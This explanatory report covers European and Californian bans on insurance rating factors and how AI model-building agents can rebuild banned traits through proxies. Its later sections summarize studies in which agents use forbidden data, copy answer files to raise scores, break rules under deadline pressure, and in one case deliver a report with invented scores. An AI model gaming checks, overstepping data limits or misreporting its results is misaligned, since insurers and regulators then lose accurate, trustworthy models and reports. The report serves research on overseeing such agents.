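The European ban on pricing insurance by sex came from the Court of Justice's ruling of March 1, 2011, in Test-Achats, a case brought by a Belgian consumer group. The Court objected that the exemption for sex-based premiums had no end date, so a law meant to bring about equal treatment could have permitted unequal treatment forever. The ruling did not depend on any flaw in insurers' statistics, and HFW's *End to gender discrimination*, a law firm's summary, calls the statistical link between sex and claims "unequivocal". Whether courts or legislatures should decide such matters is controversial, and the law professor Tamara Hervey raises the question in a commentary from Newcastle University (2016).

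*You want car insurance?* (2011), a statistician's column in The Times, reported that the writer could insure a 20-year-old daughter for £1,500, but that a son of the same age would have cost £2,300. An insurer that could no longer ask about sex therefore had a strong incentive to find something that revealed it, and the column's title joked about measuring customers' fingers and feet. Pinsent Masons' *Test Achats*, written by lawyers for insurers, warned that using shoe size to infer sex would be unlawful. It added that charging builders more might be indirect discrimination, even if builders did have more crashes, because most builders are men.

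Occupation was the proxy that worried people most. In a talk to Irish actuaries, Grennan (2012) asked whether nursing itself justified a lower premium or was only a proxy for gender. InsuranceNewsNet's *Gender Neutral Insurance* quoted the director of AA Insurance as saying, just before the ban took effect, that it had led insurers to reassess how they used age, occupation, postcode and car model. The AA expected the youngest women to face the largest increases, often up to 30%. But student nurses, 90% of whom were women, could expect to pay the same or less, according to Actuarial Post's *'Unfair' insurance Christmas present from EU*. This pattern would have appeared whether insurers had started using occupation in place of sex or had looked at occupation more carefully and found that nurses were good drivers.

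The credit rating agency Fitch argued that occupation reveals a driver's habits and lifestyle rather than acting as a proxy for sex, according to Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*. As evidence, Fitch cited a 2011 survey in which harbor pilots, who are mostly men, received lower quotes than state-enrolled nurses, who are mostly women. The survey can't show whether the ban led to a proxy effect, because insurers could still use sex at the time and any such effect would appear only after they refitted their models without it.

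Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, estimated how large the proxy effect would be, using 2011 data on about 37,700 single-driver car liability policies from one German insurer. They first reproduced the insurer's premiums using all of its rating factors, including sex, and then compared two ways of complying with the ban. One was to drop sex and refit the model, which they expected most insurers to do. The other was to keep the full model's weights and average its predictions over sex, which prevents other variables from absorbing the effect of sex.

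The two methods gave nearly the same prices for most ages, but they differed significantly for young and old drivers, and most of all for young women. Engine power may help explain this, since men drove more powerful cars than women at almost every age, and the difference was clearest among the young.

| Age | Men's average engine power | Women's average engine power | Correlation between engine power and being a woman |
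|---|---|---|---|
| 21–25 | 78 kW | 59 kW | −0.31 |
| 31–35 | 86 kW | 67 kW | −0.24 |
| 51–55 | 82 kW | 71 kW | −0.15 |
| 66–70 | 87 kW | 71 kW | −0.19 |

Among drivers in their early twenties, engine power predicts sex fairly well, and sex also predicts cost. At age 50, engine power still predicts sex to some extent, but sex probably makes little difference to the price. An average across all customers could therefore hide a substantial proxy effect among young drivers.

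The study used prices from before the ban to predict what insurers would do afterwards, and only about 0.3% of the policyholders were under 21. It makes substitution in car insurance more plausible but does not show that any insurer did it. Aseervatham and colleagues also found that small adjustments to the pricing formula could easily make the proxy effect stronger, which is a concern if software is trying thousands of formulas.

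Health insurance provides better evidence of cross-subsidy. Germans who meet certain conditions can choose between public health insurance and a private policy. *The effect of a ban on gender-based pricing on risk selection* (2020) found that the unisex rule made women more likely, relative to men, to switch from public to private insurance, but did not affect the gap between men and women in switching the other way. Women have higher health costs on average, so the private insurers' customers became more expensive as a group.

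A cross-subsidy can raise the average price by attracting more people from the costlier group. If two equally large groups cost $400 and $600 per person a year, an insurer can break even by charging everyone $500. If that price attracts 20% more people from the costlier group, the average cost rises to about $509. Drivers are less free to respond this way because the law requires them to have liability insurance. Even so, Aseervatham and colleagues cite forecasts that unisex car premiums in Belgium and the Netherlands would exceed the old average, perhaps because insurers would have to redesign their prices and would be unsure who their customers would be. They also cite several scholars who think insurers exaggerate the danger of low-risk customers leaving.

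### Marital status in California

In September 2026 California's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, proposed to stop car insurers from using marital status to set rates, which has been optional there since 1996. Lara argues that prices should depend on "how you drive, not whether you're married", and that a personal circumstance like this has "nothing to do with how someone behaves behind the wheel", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026).

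Insurers defend marital status as a valid part of risk-based pricing. InsuranceNewsNet's *Could marital status be the next insurance rating factor to fall?* (2026) notes that California regulators may approve an optional factor only if it is substantially related to risk, and they have accepted marital status for about 30 years. If married drivers do have fewer claims, ending its use will make them pay more than they cost to insure and single drivers pay less.

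Lara's point is about causes and the insurers' point is about prediction, so both could be right. For instance, married people might have fewer accidents because they drive less at night, not because marriage makes them better drivers. An insurer that could record the real cause would lose little by dropping marital status. Without that information, it would have more to gain from a substitute, such as a second driver of similar age on the policy or joint ownership of the car. California insurers are still allowed to use marital status, so substitution there is only a possibility so far.

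### Why legislators ban a trait that predicts cost

Legislators and courts have given several reasons for these bans, and each has different implications for proxies. *Ensuring trustworthy use of artificial intelligence and big data analytics* lists the reasons race is a suspect classification in US constitutional law. There is a history of racial discrimination, people can't change their race, race has no bearing on their ability to contribute to society, and a racial group may lack the political power to defend itself.

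If the main reason for forbidding a trait is that people can't control it, then charging more for long mileage is acceptable, even if men drive more than women, because anyone can drive less. This reason doesn't explain California's proposal very well, since people choose whether to marry. Lara's reason is that prices should reflect conduct, which would also count against a discount for joint ownership of a car.

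If Black Americans died younger because discrimination had kept them poor, then charging them higher premiums added to the harm that discrimination had done. A company that switched from pricing by race to pricing by poor housing would still be charging many of the same people more for the same reason. By this standard, MetLife's map was objectionable whether or not anyone drew it with race in mind.

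The European debate often appeals to a different idea, that insurers should treat customers as individuals and not as members of a group. This makes more sense as a claim about which groupings people find acceptable, because every rating factor groups people, so taking the idea literally would rule out insurance pricing altogether. Aseervatham and colleagues cite a survey in five European countries in which respondents generally accepted that insurers charge different prices, but found sex and age the least acceptable factors.

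### Giving the same ban to an agent

With a model-building agent in 1966, MetLife could have supplied its past applications, with the answers about race removed, and asked which applicants deserved a background check. The agent might well have produced a list of neighborhoods much like the one the company's researchers drew up. Substitution can happen without anyone deciding on it, because a search for accuracy tends to produce it once the trait is gone. By contrast, an insurer that avoids customers has to decide where to send salespeople, and one that accepts a cross-subsidy has to decide to tolerate a less accurate model.

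There would also have been no memo explaining that the list was meant to replace race. The agent's log would show that it tried a variable, the score improved and it kept the variable. Under some definitions of proxy discrimination, that would be enough to clear the insurer. A comparison of definitions by the NAIC (2021), the association of US state insurance regulators, includes one from a national council of insurance legislators that limits the term to "the intentional substitution of a neutral factor" for a trait such as race. MetLife's memos are evidence of that intent, which an agent that had only searched for accuracy would have lacked. The comparison also includes a broader approach, under which the test is whether a variable acts even partly as a statistical proxy for race, ethnicity or income, and this can be determined whether or not anyone intended the result.

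An agent may also be unable to tell why the trait is missing, because a column removed to comply with the law looks the same as one that somebody forgot to export. Reconstructing missing information from other columns is good practice in ordinary data analysis, so an agent that reconstructed sex or race could be doing its job well as far as it could tell. An agent built on a language model may have been trained on text about Test-Achats, but it has little reason to connect the case with a particular file unless someone tells it where the company sells its policies and why the column is missing.

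Telling the agent "do not use race" would help only a little, since MetLife's map would have satisfied that instruction. Explaining the ban's purpose would give the agent grounds to question a variable like neighborhood, though the agent would also have to know which of the possible reasons applied. Even understanding the purpose would not guarantee that the agent respected it. MetLife's staff knew why New York and New Jersey wanted to end the collection of data on race, and they used the time before the rules took effect to prepare a replacement.

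## How agents build predictive models and where proxies enter

*Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) describes agents that use a language model to write complete modelling programs. The agents score each program on held-out data, meaning records that the program did not use for fitting. They usually deliver the best program as a Python script with its predictions.

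### The search loop

AIDE, which Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues describe in *AIDE* (2025), is an early agent of this kind whose code is public. Newer agents are more capable, but Richter and colleagues were still testing AIDE in 2026, and its steps are simple enough to follow in full:

1. The agent reads the task description and a short preview of the data, with details such as the number of rows and the column names.
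2. The language model writes a brief plan, for example a GLM with drivers grouped by age, and a program that carries it out.
3. The agent runs the program, which fits a model to one part of the data and computes a score on the rest. If the program crashes, the language model reads the error message and tries to repair the code.
4. Once it has a few working drafts, the agent usually takes the best one, asks the language model for exactly one change, and runs the revised program.
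5. The agent repeats this for a fixed number of rounds and delivers the program with the best score. In *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), each complete run of AIDE produced 30 programs.

Jiang and colleagues write the agent's goal as

s* = argmax h(s), for s in S

where S is the set of possible programs and h(s) is the score of program s. Nothing in this formula refers to protected attributes. An insurer that wants to keep proxies out has to change the score or restrict the programs and data. Otherwise, it can only put an instruction in the task description and rely on the language model to follow it.

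Making one change at a time is useful for oversight because the agent's record shows how much the score moved when it added a particular variable. But this applies only to revisions, since a first draft may put twenty columns into a model at once.

Older automated modelling, often called AutoML, searches a list of options that its designers chose in advance. H2O, for example, tries six types of algorithm with various settings. It can't look up census data on its own, whereas an agent can do anything it can write code for. On 16 prediction competitions with tabular data, the agent AIDE beat an average of 51% of human entrants, compared with 35% for H2O. Across a larger set of competitions, AIDE's language model fees were less than $1.50 for most tasks. These results date from early 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then.

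### Where a proxy can enter

Proxies enter most simply through the insurer's own data file. An agent's first draft of a model can easily include a column such as the length of a customer's commute, and so introduce its proxy effect.

Interactions can carry information that their components lack. Suppose that in the invented population, half of each group pay monthly and half of each group drive an older car. Neither fact alone helps predict a customer's group. But if 80% of group 1 do both or neither, compared with 20% of group 0, a feature that marks these customers would be as informative about the group as the email provider was. Testing the columns one at a time would miss this pattern, and a GLM with a separate multiplier for each column couldn't use it until the agent added the feature.

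Occupation raises a different problem, because it can have hundreds of values with few claims in each. A common solution is target encoding, which replaces each category with the average claim cost of its members in the training data. Suppose an occupation has no effect on cost, and a share s of its members belong to group 1. If commuting habits within each group are the same in every occupation, the average cost for that occupation is

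420 + 260s

because group 1 costs an average of $680 per person and group 0 costs $420. An occupation that is 90% group 1 gets the value 654, and one that is 10% group 1 gets 446. The new column is a measure of group membership, expressed in dollars. Its name might be "average past cost by occupation", which sounds like actuarial evidence.

Neural networks can do something similar with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent items, with similar numbers for similar items. *Tab-TRM* (Padayachy, Richman and Wüthrich, 2026) explains that insurance models can learn embeddings for categories such as occupation, region and vehicle type while they learn to predict claims. Occupations with similar claims patterns may get similar embeddings, including those whose patterns are similar because the same group tends to hold them.

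Location raises the same problem on a larger scale. An agent can group thousands of postcodes with similar claims into a few territories. In a segregated city, these territories may separate ethnic groups, even if the agent used only map coordinates and past claims.

Agents can also bring in outside data. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) note in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy risks, that more autonomous agents write their own database queries and choose which sources to join, without a person inspecting each action. An agent that wanted the average income in each postcode might import a whole census table, including the share of residents in each ethnic group. This would bring race back into the data as a neighbourhood average, even if the insurer had deleted it from its own records.

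Free text is harder to check because it can contain almost anything. An inspector's notes on a house might mention a wheelchair ramp or a religious symbol, and a feature an agent builds from those notes could encode either one. Actuaries have used text for some time. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) cites work from 2010 that extracted keywords from claim descriptions and added them to GLMs.

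### Why the score keeps an irrelevant variable

Suppose the agent's best program for the invented population uses only commute length, x, and the next revision adds the email provider, z. Adding the email provider reduces the average squared error by about 1,700, only because it helps reveal the customer's group. Chance variation in claims, with the standard deviation of $3,000 assumed earlier, contributes 9,000,000 to that error, so the improvement is only about 0.02%.

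The agent's chance of detecting such a small improvement depends on how many policies it holds out for scoring. The table is for an agent that has plenty of other data for estimating the weights.

| Held-out policies | Chance that the model with email scores better |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59% |
| 10,000 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

AIDE returns the program with the highest score, however small its lead. Given as many policies as a large insurer has, AIDE is almost certain to keep the email variable.

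A variable unrelated to claims or the group would sometimes appear to improve predictions by chance, and an agent that tried hundreds of such variables would probably keep a few. Testing the final model on new data, the usual protection, would expose them because the luck would not repeat. It would not rule out email, because the gain from email is real and would appear again in any large sample from the same population.

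Adding the email variable would improve a model's results on some fairness checks. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) describes a prototype in which separate agents prepare insurance data, fit a model of claims, review it and explain it. Its fairness check compares predicted with observed claims for groups defined by characteristics such as age and population density. In the invented population, a model that uses only the commute underestimates the average cost of group 1 by $64. Adding email reduces the error to $47, and identifying the group perfectly would reduce it to zero. Because this kind of check measures how accurate predictions are for each group, a model can do better on it by using a closer proxy for the forbidden trait.

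### What a language model adds

Everything described so far could happen in a search that uses no outside knowledge. An older AutoML system treats a college's name as an arbitrary label, but a language model has learned about the college from its training text, along with which communities tend to have a particular surname or live in a particular neighbourhood. AIDE gives the language model the column names before it writes any code, so this knowledge can shape the first draft.

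Researchers have deliberately used such knowledge to improve predictions. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (Blier-Wong and Kusmenko, 2026) cites a method called CAAFE, which gives a language model a description of a dataset and repeatedly asks it for code that creates new features. The method improved average performance across 14 datasets.

This knowledge matters most for small categories. Suppose an insurer knows which college each customer attended and has 40 customers from each one. Claims vary so much that the average for 40 people has a standard error of about $470, too large to reveal a $200 difference at any single college. But a language model could group 100 colleges whose students mostly belong to group 1. The average for those 4,000 customers would have a standard error of about $47, so the difference would be easy to detect. A purely statistical search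 would have to find that grouping among an enormous number of alternatives.

The same knowledge could also help an insurer. A language model that recognizes what a list of surnames indicates can leave the column out and explain why, if it follows the rules it was given.

### Pricing from a written description

Blier-Wong and Kusmenko tested a more direct way to use a language model in pricing. They turned each customer's record into a short written description, with the driver's age, region, vehicle and so on. An embedding model, which is a language model that outputs numbers instead of text, converted each description into a list of between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers. A standard technique called principal component analysis then reduced these to a smaller set, typically 48, that kept the main differences between customers. Finally, they fitted an ordinary GLM to those components:

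ln(expected claims) = ln(time insured) + γ₀ + γ₁c₁ + … + γ₄₈c₄₈

Here c₁ to c₄₈ are the customer's components and each γ is a weight estimated from past claims. The language model never sets a price, and the same description always produces the same result.

The study used about 677,000 French car insurance policies and measured error by Poisson deviance (lower is better). When trained on only 500 policies, a conventional GLM scored 1.208 and the best embedding version scored 0.359. With 500,000 policies, the scores were 0.321 and 0.312, although several embedding versions did worse than the conventional GLM. A flexible machine learning model using the original variables scored 0.315, so an insurer with plenty of data could get most of that gain without a language model.

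An embedding contains no facts beyond those in the description, so it can't reveal more about a protected attribute than the original fields do together. But it can give combinations of those fields to a GLM that would otherwise treat each field separately. It also removes the table of multipliers that makes a GLM easy to check. Each of the 48 weights applies to a mixture of the fields, so nobody can look up what a customer pays for living in a particular region.

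In a separate test, Blier-Wong and Kusmenko sorted customers into ten clusters using only the embeddings and no claims data. Claim frequency still ranged from 0.080 to 0.153 a year across the clusters, mostly because they separated customers by vehicle brand, area and vehicle age. A protected attribute that varied by area would therefore differ between the clusters too.

In another test, the researchers added a line giving the customer's race to each description, without refitting the model. Adding "Race: White" raised predicted claims by an average of 14.6%, and "Race: Black" raised them by 12.8%. Adding a favourite colour raised them by 16.1%, and a height of 175 cm by 20.9%. The predictions apparently rose because the extra line was unfamiliar, whatever it contained. As Blier-Wong and Kusmenko point out, the test does not show that the system responds to race in particular.

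### Inferring race from a college

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) found more direct evidence in lending. They asked five language models from 2024 to act as loan officers and set interest rates for 197 simulated mortgage applicants. Each applicant appeared twice with identical finances, once as a graduate of Howard University, which is historically Black, and once as a graduate of Brigham Young University, where less than 1% of students are Black. The applications did not mention race.

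The table shows how much more the Howard graduate paid on average, in hundredths of a percentage point. The last column gives the share of applicants whose two versions received different rates when the model was given their full finances.

| Model | Credit score only | Full finances | Share with different rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 42 | 4 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 1 | 16 | 14% |
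| Mistral v0.3 | 27 | 1 | 11% |
| Command R | −13 | 12 | 51% |
| Command R+ | 24 | 12 | 26% |

When given full financial information, all five models charged the Howard graduate more on average, though the gaps were small. For Mistral, which Cook and Kazinnik analyzed in most detail, the average difference was not statistically significant. The two universities also differ in religion and location, and a model could have responded to either. Cook and Kazinnik report that the university's name activated the same model layers as an explicit mention of race. This is weak evidence that the models responded to race, because a single layer can process many kinds of information.

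These models set the rates themselves, while an agent that builds a pricing model writes code that fits the weights to claims data. A language model's prejudice about Howard graduates would therefore not directly affect premiums. Its knowledge of who attends Howard could still affect them if the agent used it to create a feature that groups colleges, and those groups differed in past claims.

### Passive, constructed and knowing recovery

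A trait's recovery is passive when the agent fits a model to the columns it received and one of them absorbs the trait's effect, as the commute does. It is constructed when the agent builds a feature, such as a target-encoded occupation, that is more strongly associated with the trait than the raw columns were, without identifying what the feature represents. It is knowing when the language model's plan, comments or code refer to the trait, for example in a function that assigns a probable ethnicity to each surname.

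Passive, constructed and knowing recovery can all produce the same prices and the same score, but they leave different evidence. Passive recovery shows up only in the model's weights, and finding it requires data on the protected attribute. Constructed recovery also leaves the code that creates the feature, and a reviewer can test what the feature predicts. Knowing recovery is the easiest to find because a reviewer can read the code. It also comes closest to the intentional substitution that some legal definitions require.

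But a program with no incriminating comment may still use a proxy. It could, for example, sort colleges into "type A" and "type B" without explaining why. In the lending study, Cook and Kazinnik allowed the models to answer only with a number, so nothing in the answers could have shown that the college had influenced the rate.

### What insurers were using in 2026

The public evidence suggests that insurers were interested in agents but mostly did not let them build pricing models alone. The American Academy of Actuaries' *AI Use Cases in Insurance and Pension* (2026) lists uses that companies had adopted or were considering in June. These include risk classification models that keep learning from new claims, and software that makes routine choices in calculating how much rates should change and refers the more important ones to a person. The list does not include an agent that builds a pricing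 model by itself, but the Academy says the list is not exhaustive.

Suppliers were already selling agents for parts of the work. *Agentic AI for actuaries*, from the pricing software company Akur8, proposes that agents build and update the more tedious parts of a rating structure while actuaries keep responsibility for judgment. Deloitte's *Autonomous AI agents transforming insurance pricing analysis* advertises an agent that reads a competitor's filed rate manual and reconstructs the pricing algorithm step by step. An insurer that copied the competitor's rating territories would also copy any proxy effects in them.

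Adoption figures are weak evidence of how often agents build pricing models. Beinsure's *Sapiens Insurance AI Maturity Index* (2026) reports a survey by Sapiens, an insurance software company, in which 87% of respondents called agentic AI a priority and 16% had adopted it. Those figures cover every use of agents, including customer service and claims. In December, *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reported on exploratory research from MIT and the Society of Actuaries. The research found that oversight designed for models with predictable outputs was working poorly for generative AI. In July, Custers and Aslansefat still described the use of language model agents in actuarial risk modelling as "largely unexplored". Their prototype ran on small open models and came within about 2% of a standard model's error.

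These accounts come from a professional body, suppliers, researchers and the trade press, not from insurers' or regulators' own documents, so they could easily miss work that companies keep private.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an agent recovering a banned trait in live insurance pricing. The risk is inferred from how the search works, experiments in related fields and the behaviour of older statistical models. The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, because many insurers hold no data on race and could easily miss the problem.

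## Whether agents keep to modelling rules

An insurer could tell a model-building agent not to use a protected attribute or anything that stands in for one. No published experiment appears to have tested whether an agent would comply while pricing insurance, but researchers have tested agents on other modelling rules, mostly in medicine and general prediction tasks. Without a rule, the agents usually used whatever predicted the outcome. Vague requests for fairness changed little, but precise bans on particular data worked well with recent models.

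### When nobody mentions a rule

Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, asked ten language models to write programs that train a predictive model, and let them choose which columns to use. One of the seven tasks was to predict insurance charges from data that included age, sex, region, body mass index and smoking. Across all the tasks, about 88% of programs used a given sensitive column, such as race or sex, as an input. The language models were selective about which columns they kept. Llama 3.3 70B used 89% of the sensitive columns but only 11% of the irrelevant ones the researchers had added, such as a person's favourite colour.

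Not all of these choices would break insurance law, since many places let insurers price by age. But the language models chose columns by whether they seemed likely to predict the outcome, which is the wrong test for a banned trait. Asking them in general terms to avoid biased code did little to change this. They still often used sensitive columns even when the instructions explicitly prohibited it.

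These language models, most of them now old, wrote each program in one attempt and never ran it. Bui and colleagues also counted only the sensitive columns themselves and left proxies, such as zip codes, to future research.

### Asking for fairness

Richter and colleagues tested complete agents that run and revise their own programs. They gave AIDE and Amazon's agent MLZero more than 17,000 skin images, labelled by skin tone, and asked for a model that detects cancer. They wrote four versions of the instructions, each more detailed than the last, and ran each agent seven times with each version. The researchers then tested the finished models on 656 images from a separate collection.

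| Instruction | AIDE | MLZero |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the images | No use of skin tone | About half the programs used skin tone as an input |
| Also "Be fair towards skin tone" | No use of skin tone and no fairness measurement | Programs used skin tone as an input, with no adjustment aimed at skin tone |
| Also minimize the accuracy gap between light and dark skin | 3 of 7 measured the gap and tried to reduce it | 2 of 7 reported accuracy by skin tone |
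| Also consider specific methods, such as reweighting | All 7 measured the gap and tried to reduce it | 2 of 7 reweighted the data by skin tone |

More detailed instructions changed the code but did not reliably make the models fairer. For the darkest skin tones, accuracy was often close to chance, and giving those images more weight did not fix this. A program written by experts, which used both overall accuracy and the gap between groups to determine when to stop training, did much better.

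The request to be fair was also ambiguous. MLZero responded by using skin tone as an input, which could be reasonable in medicine because the same disease can look different on light and dark skin. An insurer that asked for fairness across races would usually want the model to ignore race, and using skin tone as an input could be illegal.

The study is weak evidence about current agents. It covered one task with seven runs per instruction, and the language models behind both agents were more than a year old when it came out in June 2026. Richter and colleagues also had to repair AIDE, because in some early runs it delivered a report with invented scores even though no program had worked. An insurer should therefore rerun the delivered code rather than rely on the agent's reported results.

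An agent can do much better when its designers build the fairness target into the software. In *FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model inspects the data and suggests which columns are sensitive. The user chooses a fairness measure, a limit and a method for meeting it. The software then automatically searches for the most accurate model that satisfies the limit.

Dai and colleagues tried this on data about income and about law students' bar exam results. They set a limit of 0.05 on the difference between groups, with a tolerance of 0.01. All 40 results they report, from five language models, were within the tolerance. Accuracy was between 82% and 85% on the income data and about 90% on the law school data, except for one law school result of 72.5%.

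This is good evidence that agents can meet a numerical fairness target when they have data on the protected attribute. But an insurer would need a target that matches the law. One of FairAgent's measures, demographic parity, requires a model to give each group a favourable prediction equally often. The equivalent in pricing would be to charge every group the same on average. In the invented population of commuters, group 1 would pay $60 more on average even without any proxy effect, because more of its members have long commutes. To eliminate this gap, an agent would have to undercharge for long commutes, which raise costs.

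### Forbidding particular data

The closest test of a banned input is *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which asked agents to use only information available at admission to predict which patients would die in hospital. The data also included facts that hospitals record later, such as length of stay and procedures performed. Like a banned trait in insurance, these facts improve predictions but the model must not use them. The reason here is practical, since nobody has the information when the prediction is due.

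The table shows how many runs out of ten used a forbidden column in simulated patient data.

| Instruction | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the accuracy score | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Also predict at admission, with no later information | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Also expect a check for violations | 5 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Correct the model after each check | 0 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |

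The two newer models broke the rule in every run where it was not stated and in none where it was. The older models were much less reliable. Ten runs are too few to show that violations are rare, because the 95% confidence interval for zero violations in ten runs extends to a violation rate of 31%. Bao and colleagues also lack full logs for the older models and warn that other things changed between the two sets of tests.

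The researchers then tested ways of catching violations. A list of banned column names caught all ten violations at first but none after the researchers renamed the columns. It also missed forbidden data inside a combined "risk score". A check that traced every feature back to its original columns still worked in both situations. It rejected any feature whose origin the agent had not declared, but it could miss a violation if the agent declared a false origin.

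*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studied a different shortcut. Agents built models for 34 prediction tasks while a simulated user repeatedly demanded a better score. The agents could see the correct answers used to calculate that score, so they could raise it by copying the answers or training on them. They did so in 403 of 1,326 runs.

More capable agents took these shortcuts more often. The correlation between capability and shortcuts was 0.77 after five rounds of demands. This doesn't show that capable agents are more willing to break an explicit rule, because the standard instructions did not contain an explicit ban on using the answers. Chen and colleagues tested such a ban separately, with four agents on three tasks:

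| Wording | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 12 of 12 |
| Treat the answers as test data, not as data for training or tuning | 9 of 12 |
| Do not use the answers for training, tuning, calibration or direct prediction | 1 of 12 |

One agent was given the middle wording, which mentioned training on the answers but not using them directly as predictions. It decided that it should not train on the answers, then copied them into its predictions. The strictest wording worked better partly because it mentioned both uses. An insurer can write an equally complete ban on using a race column, but it can't list every combination of variables that might stand in for race.

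### Why the best score may come from a violation

An insurer may end up with a model from an agent that broke a rule, even if few agents do. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late and asked them to improve it. They scored each finished model on a million flights the agents never saw, using AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases.

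In the main comparison, three agents each ran 52 times with each of two language models, for 312 runs in total. Ten runs broke the data rules. Five trained on a file reserved for evaluation, and five calculated features from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores, and removing them reduced the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

Selection produces this result whenever breaking a rule tends to raise the score. Let p be the share of runs that break a rule. Let a be the share of rule-breaking runs that score above some threshold, and b the share of compliant runs that do. Then the probability that a run above the threshold broke a rule is

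pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

About 3% of runs broke a rule (p). Of these, 70% scored above a threshold of 0.77 (a), and no compliant runs did (b). Even if 1% of compliant runs had scored above the threshold, about 70% of all runs above it would still have been rule-breaking.

The seven highest-scoring of these 312 runs all broke a rule, so trying more often and keeping the highest-scoring run makes the problem worse. The table gives the chance of ending up with one of those seven if someone draws runs at random from the 312, with replacement, and keeps the one with the highest score.

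| Runs drawn | Chance of keeping one of the seven |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 30 | 49% |
| 100 | 90% |

Testing on hidden data did not solve this. Copying the answers, as Chen and colleagues' agents did, raises the visible score but doesn't help with new cases. Training on the evaluation file, however, gave the airline models more data from the same year as the hidden flights, so they probably predicted those flights better. A proxy can also improve predictions for new customers as well as old ones.

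Repeated attempts are still useful if someone removes the violations before comparing scores. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that keeping the best compliant model out of three attempts raised the median score from 0.7412 to 0.7493, and at least one of the three would almost always be compliant. They had to inspect the code to identify violations, so an insurer using this method would need a reliable test for them.

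Some violations make little difference to the score. *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of 1,020 finished modelling programs. The instructions stated the rules, but no software enforced them. The audit confirmed 22 violations, and excluding them changed none of the main conclusions. Thirteen of the violating programs combined four learning algorithms, which the rules did not allow.

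Proxies may also be hard to notice in a comparison of finished models. If an insurer ran an agent ten times, the tiny gain from using the email provider as a variable would probably matter far less than other differences between the ten models. But within a single run, an agent often compares two programs that differ only in that variable. The search therefore probably selects for proxies more strongly than the final choice among runs does.

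### Wording, software and pressure

The effect of an instruction can depend heavily on where an agent finds it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, put 12 language models into simulated workplaces where the only way to finish a task was to break a rule. In some versions the user stated the rule, and in others it was in an internal document that the task required the agent to consult. In some runs, the software also prompted the agents to keep going until they had finished, and restarted them when they stopped early.

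| Where the rule was | Violations, no pressure to finish | Violations, with pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98% of the cases where agents under pressure broke a rule that was in a document, the rule had appeared on their screen before they first used a work tool. In a sample of these violations, 89% of the agents had written the rule down before breaking it. Violation rates under pressure for rules in a document ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% across language models.

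This result is a reason to repeat legal restrictions in the agent's instructions, since insurers often keep them in compliance manuals or notes about their data. But the conflict in the workplace tests was unusually severe because an agent that followed the rule could not finish its task. A pricing agent can follow a ban and still deliver a working model, though perhaps a slightly less accurate one.

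Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, varied the wording of one regulation. Twelve language models had to recommend a supplier, and suppliers with the required environmental certificate cost almost twice as much as the others. When the instructions said the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models complied every time. Adding a small fine that the company was unlikely to have to pay reduced Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%, apparently because the fine cost less than a certified supplier. For an insurer, this suggests stating a ban as a requirement and leaving out the size of the fine.

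An urgent deadline had an even larger effect, reducing every model's compliance to 9% or less when the instructions described the regulation neutrally and mentioned a small fine. In the study by Chen and colleagues, harsher demands moved the average first shortcut from about round 20 to round 4. Pressure had less effect in *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026), which added an impatient customer and a reminder about satisfaction targets to a simulated bank. Violations rose only from 8.8% to 9.7%, which could be chance. The bank's unambiguous rules may have helped.

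Huyut mainly wanted to find out how much the surrounding software matters, and tested each of four language models in five software setups. One model handled 82% of cases correctly when it had to search for the bank's policies, and 94% when it had the full manual and a second copy of the model reviewed its actions. Across all four models, adding a reviewer to an otherwise identical setup reduced violations from 9.6% to 6.4%.

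The reviewer did not help with the rule that customers could withdraw from a loan within 14 days. The models handled only two thirds of those cases correctly, with or without the reviewer. They often miscounted the days, and the reviewer probably made the same mistake. A second model is therefore a poor safeguard when neither model can work out whether an action breaks a rule.

The software around an agent can also affect how often it breaks the rules in machine learning work. In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) asked agents to improve published models and looked for invalid ways of raising the score, such as writing a result directly into the code. They found these in as many as 47.9% of runs with one kind of agent software, and in none with software they designed themselves. They did not measure how many cases their checks missed, so the true rate with their own software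 may be above zero.

### From a forbidden column to a forbidden effect

Given these results, a clear instruction will probably keep a current agent from directly using a protected attribute, such as a religion column in an insurer's file. A simple check of the code can catch most exceptions. Instructions could also forbid obvious ways of reconstructing a protected attribute, such as a function that guesses ethnicity from surnames.

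A ban on proxies is harder to follow because it doesn't specify which data the agent may use. The hospital agents could go through the columns and ask when the hospital would have recorded each one. A pricing agent has no similar test for deciding what to do with commute length. Part of that variable's weight reflects the real cost of commuting, and the rest is a proxy effect. Dropping the variable loses legitimate information, but keeping it at full weight overcharges people who resemble the costlier group.

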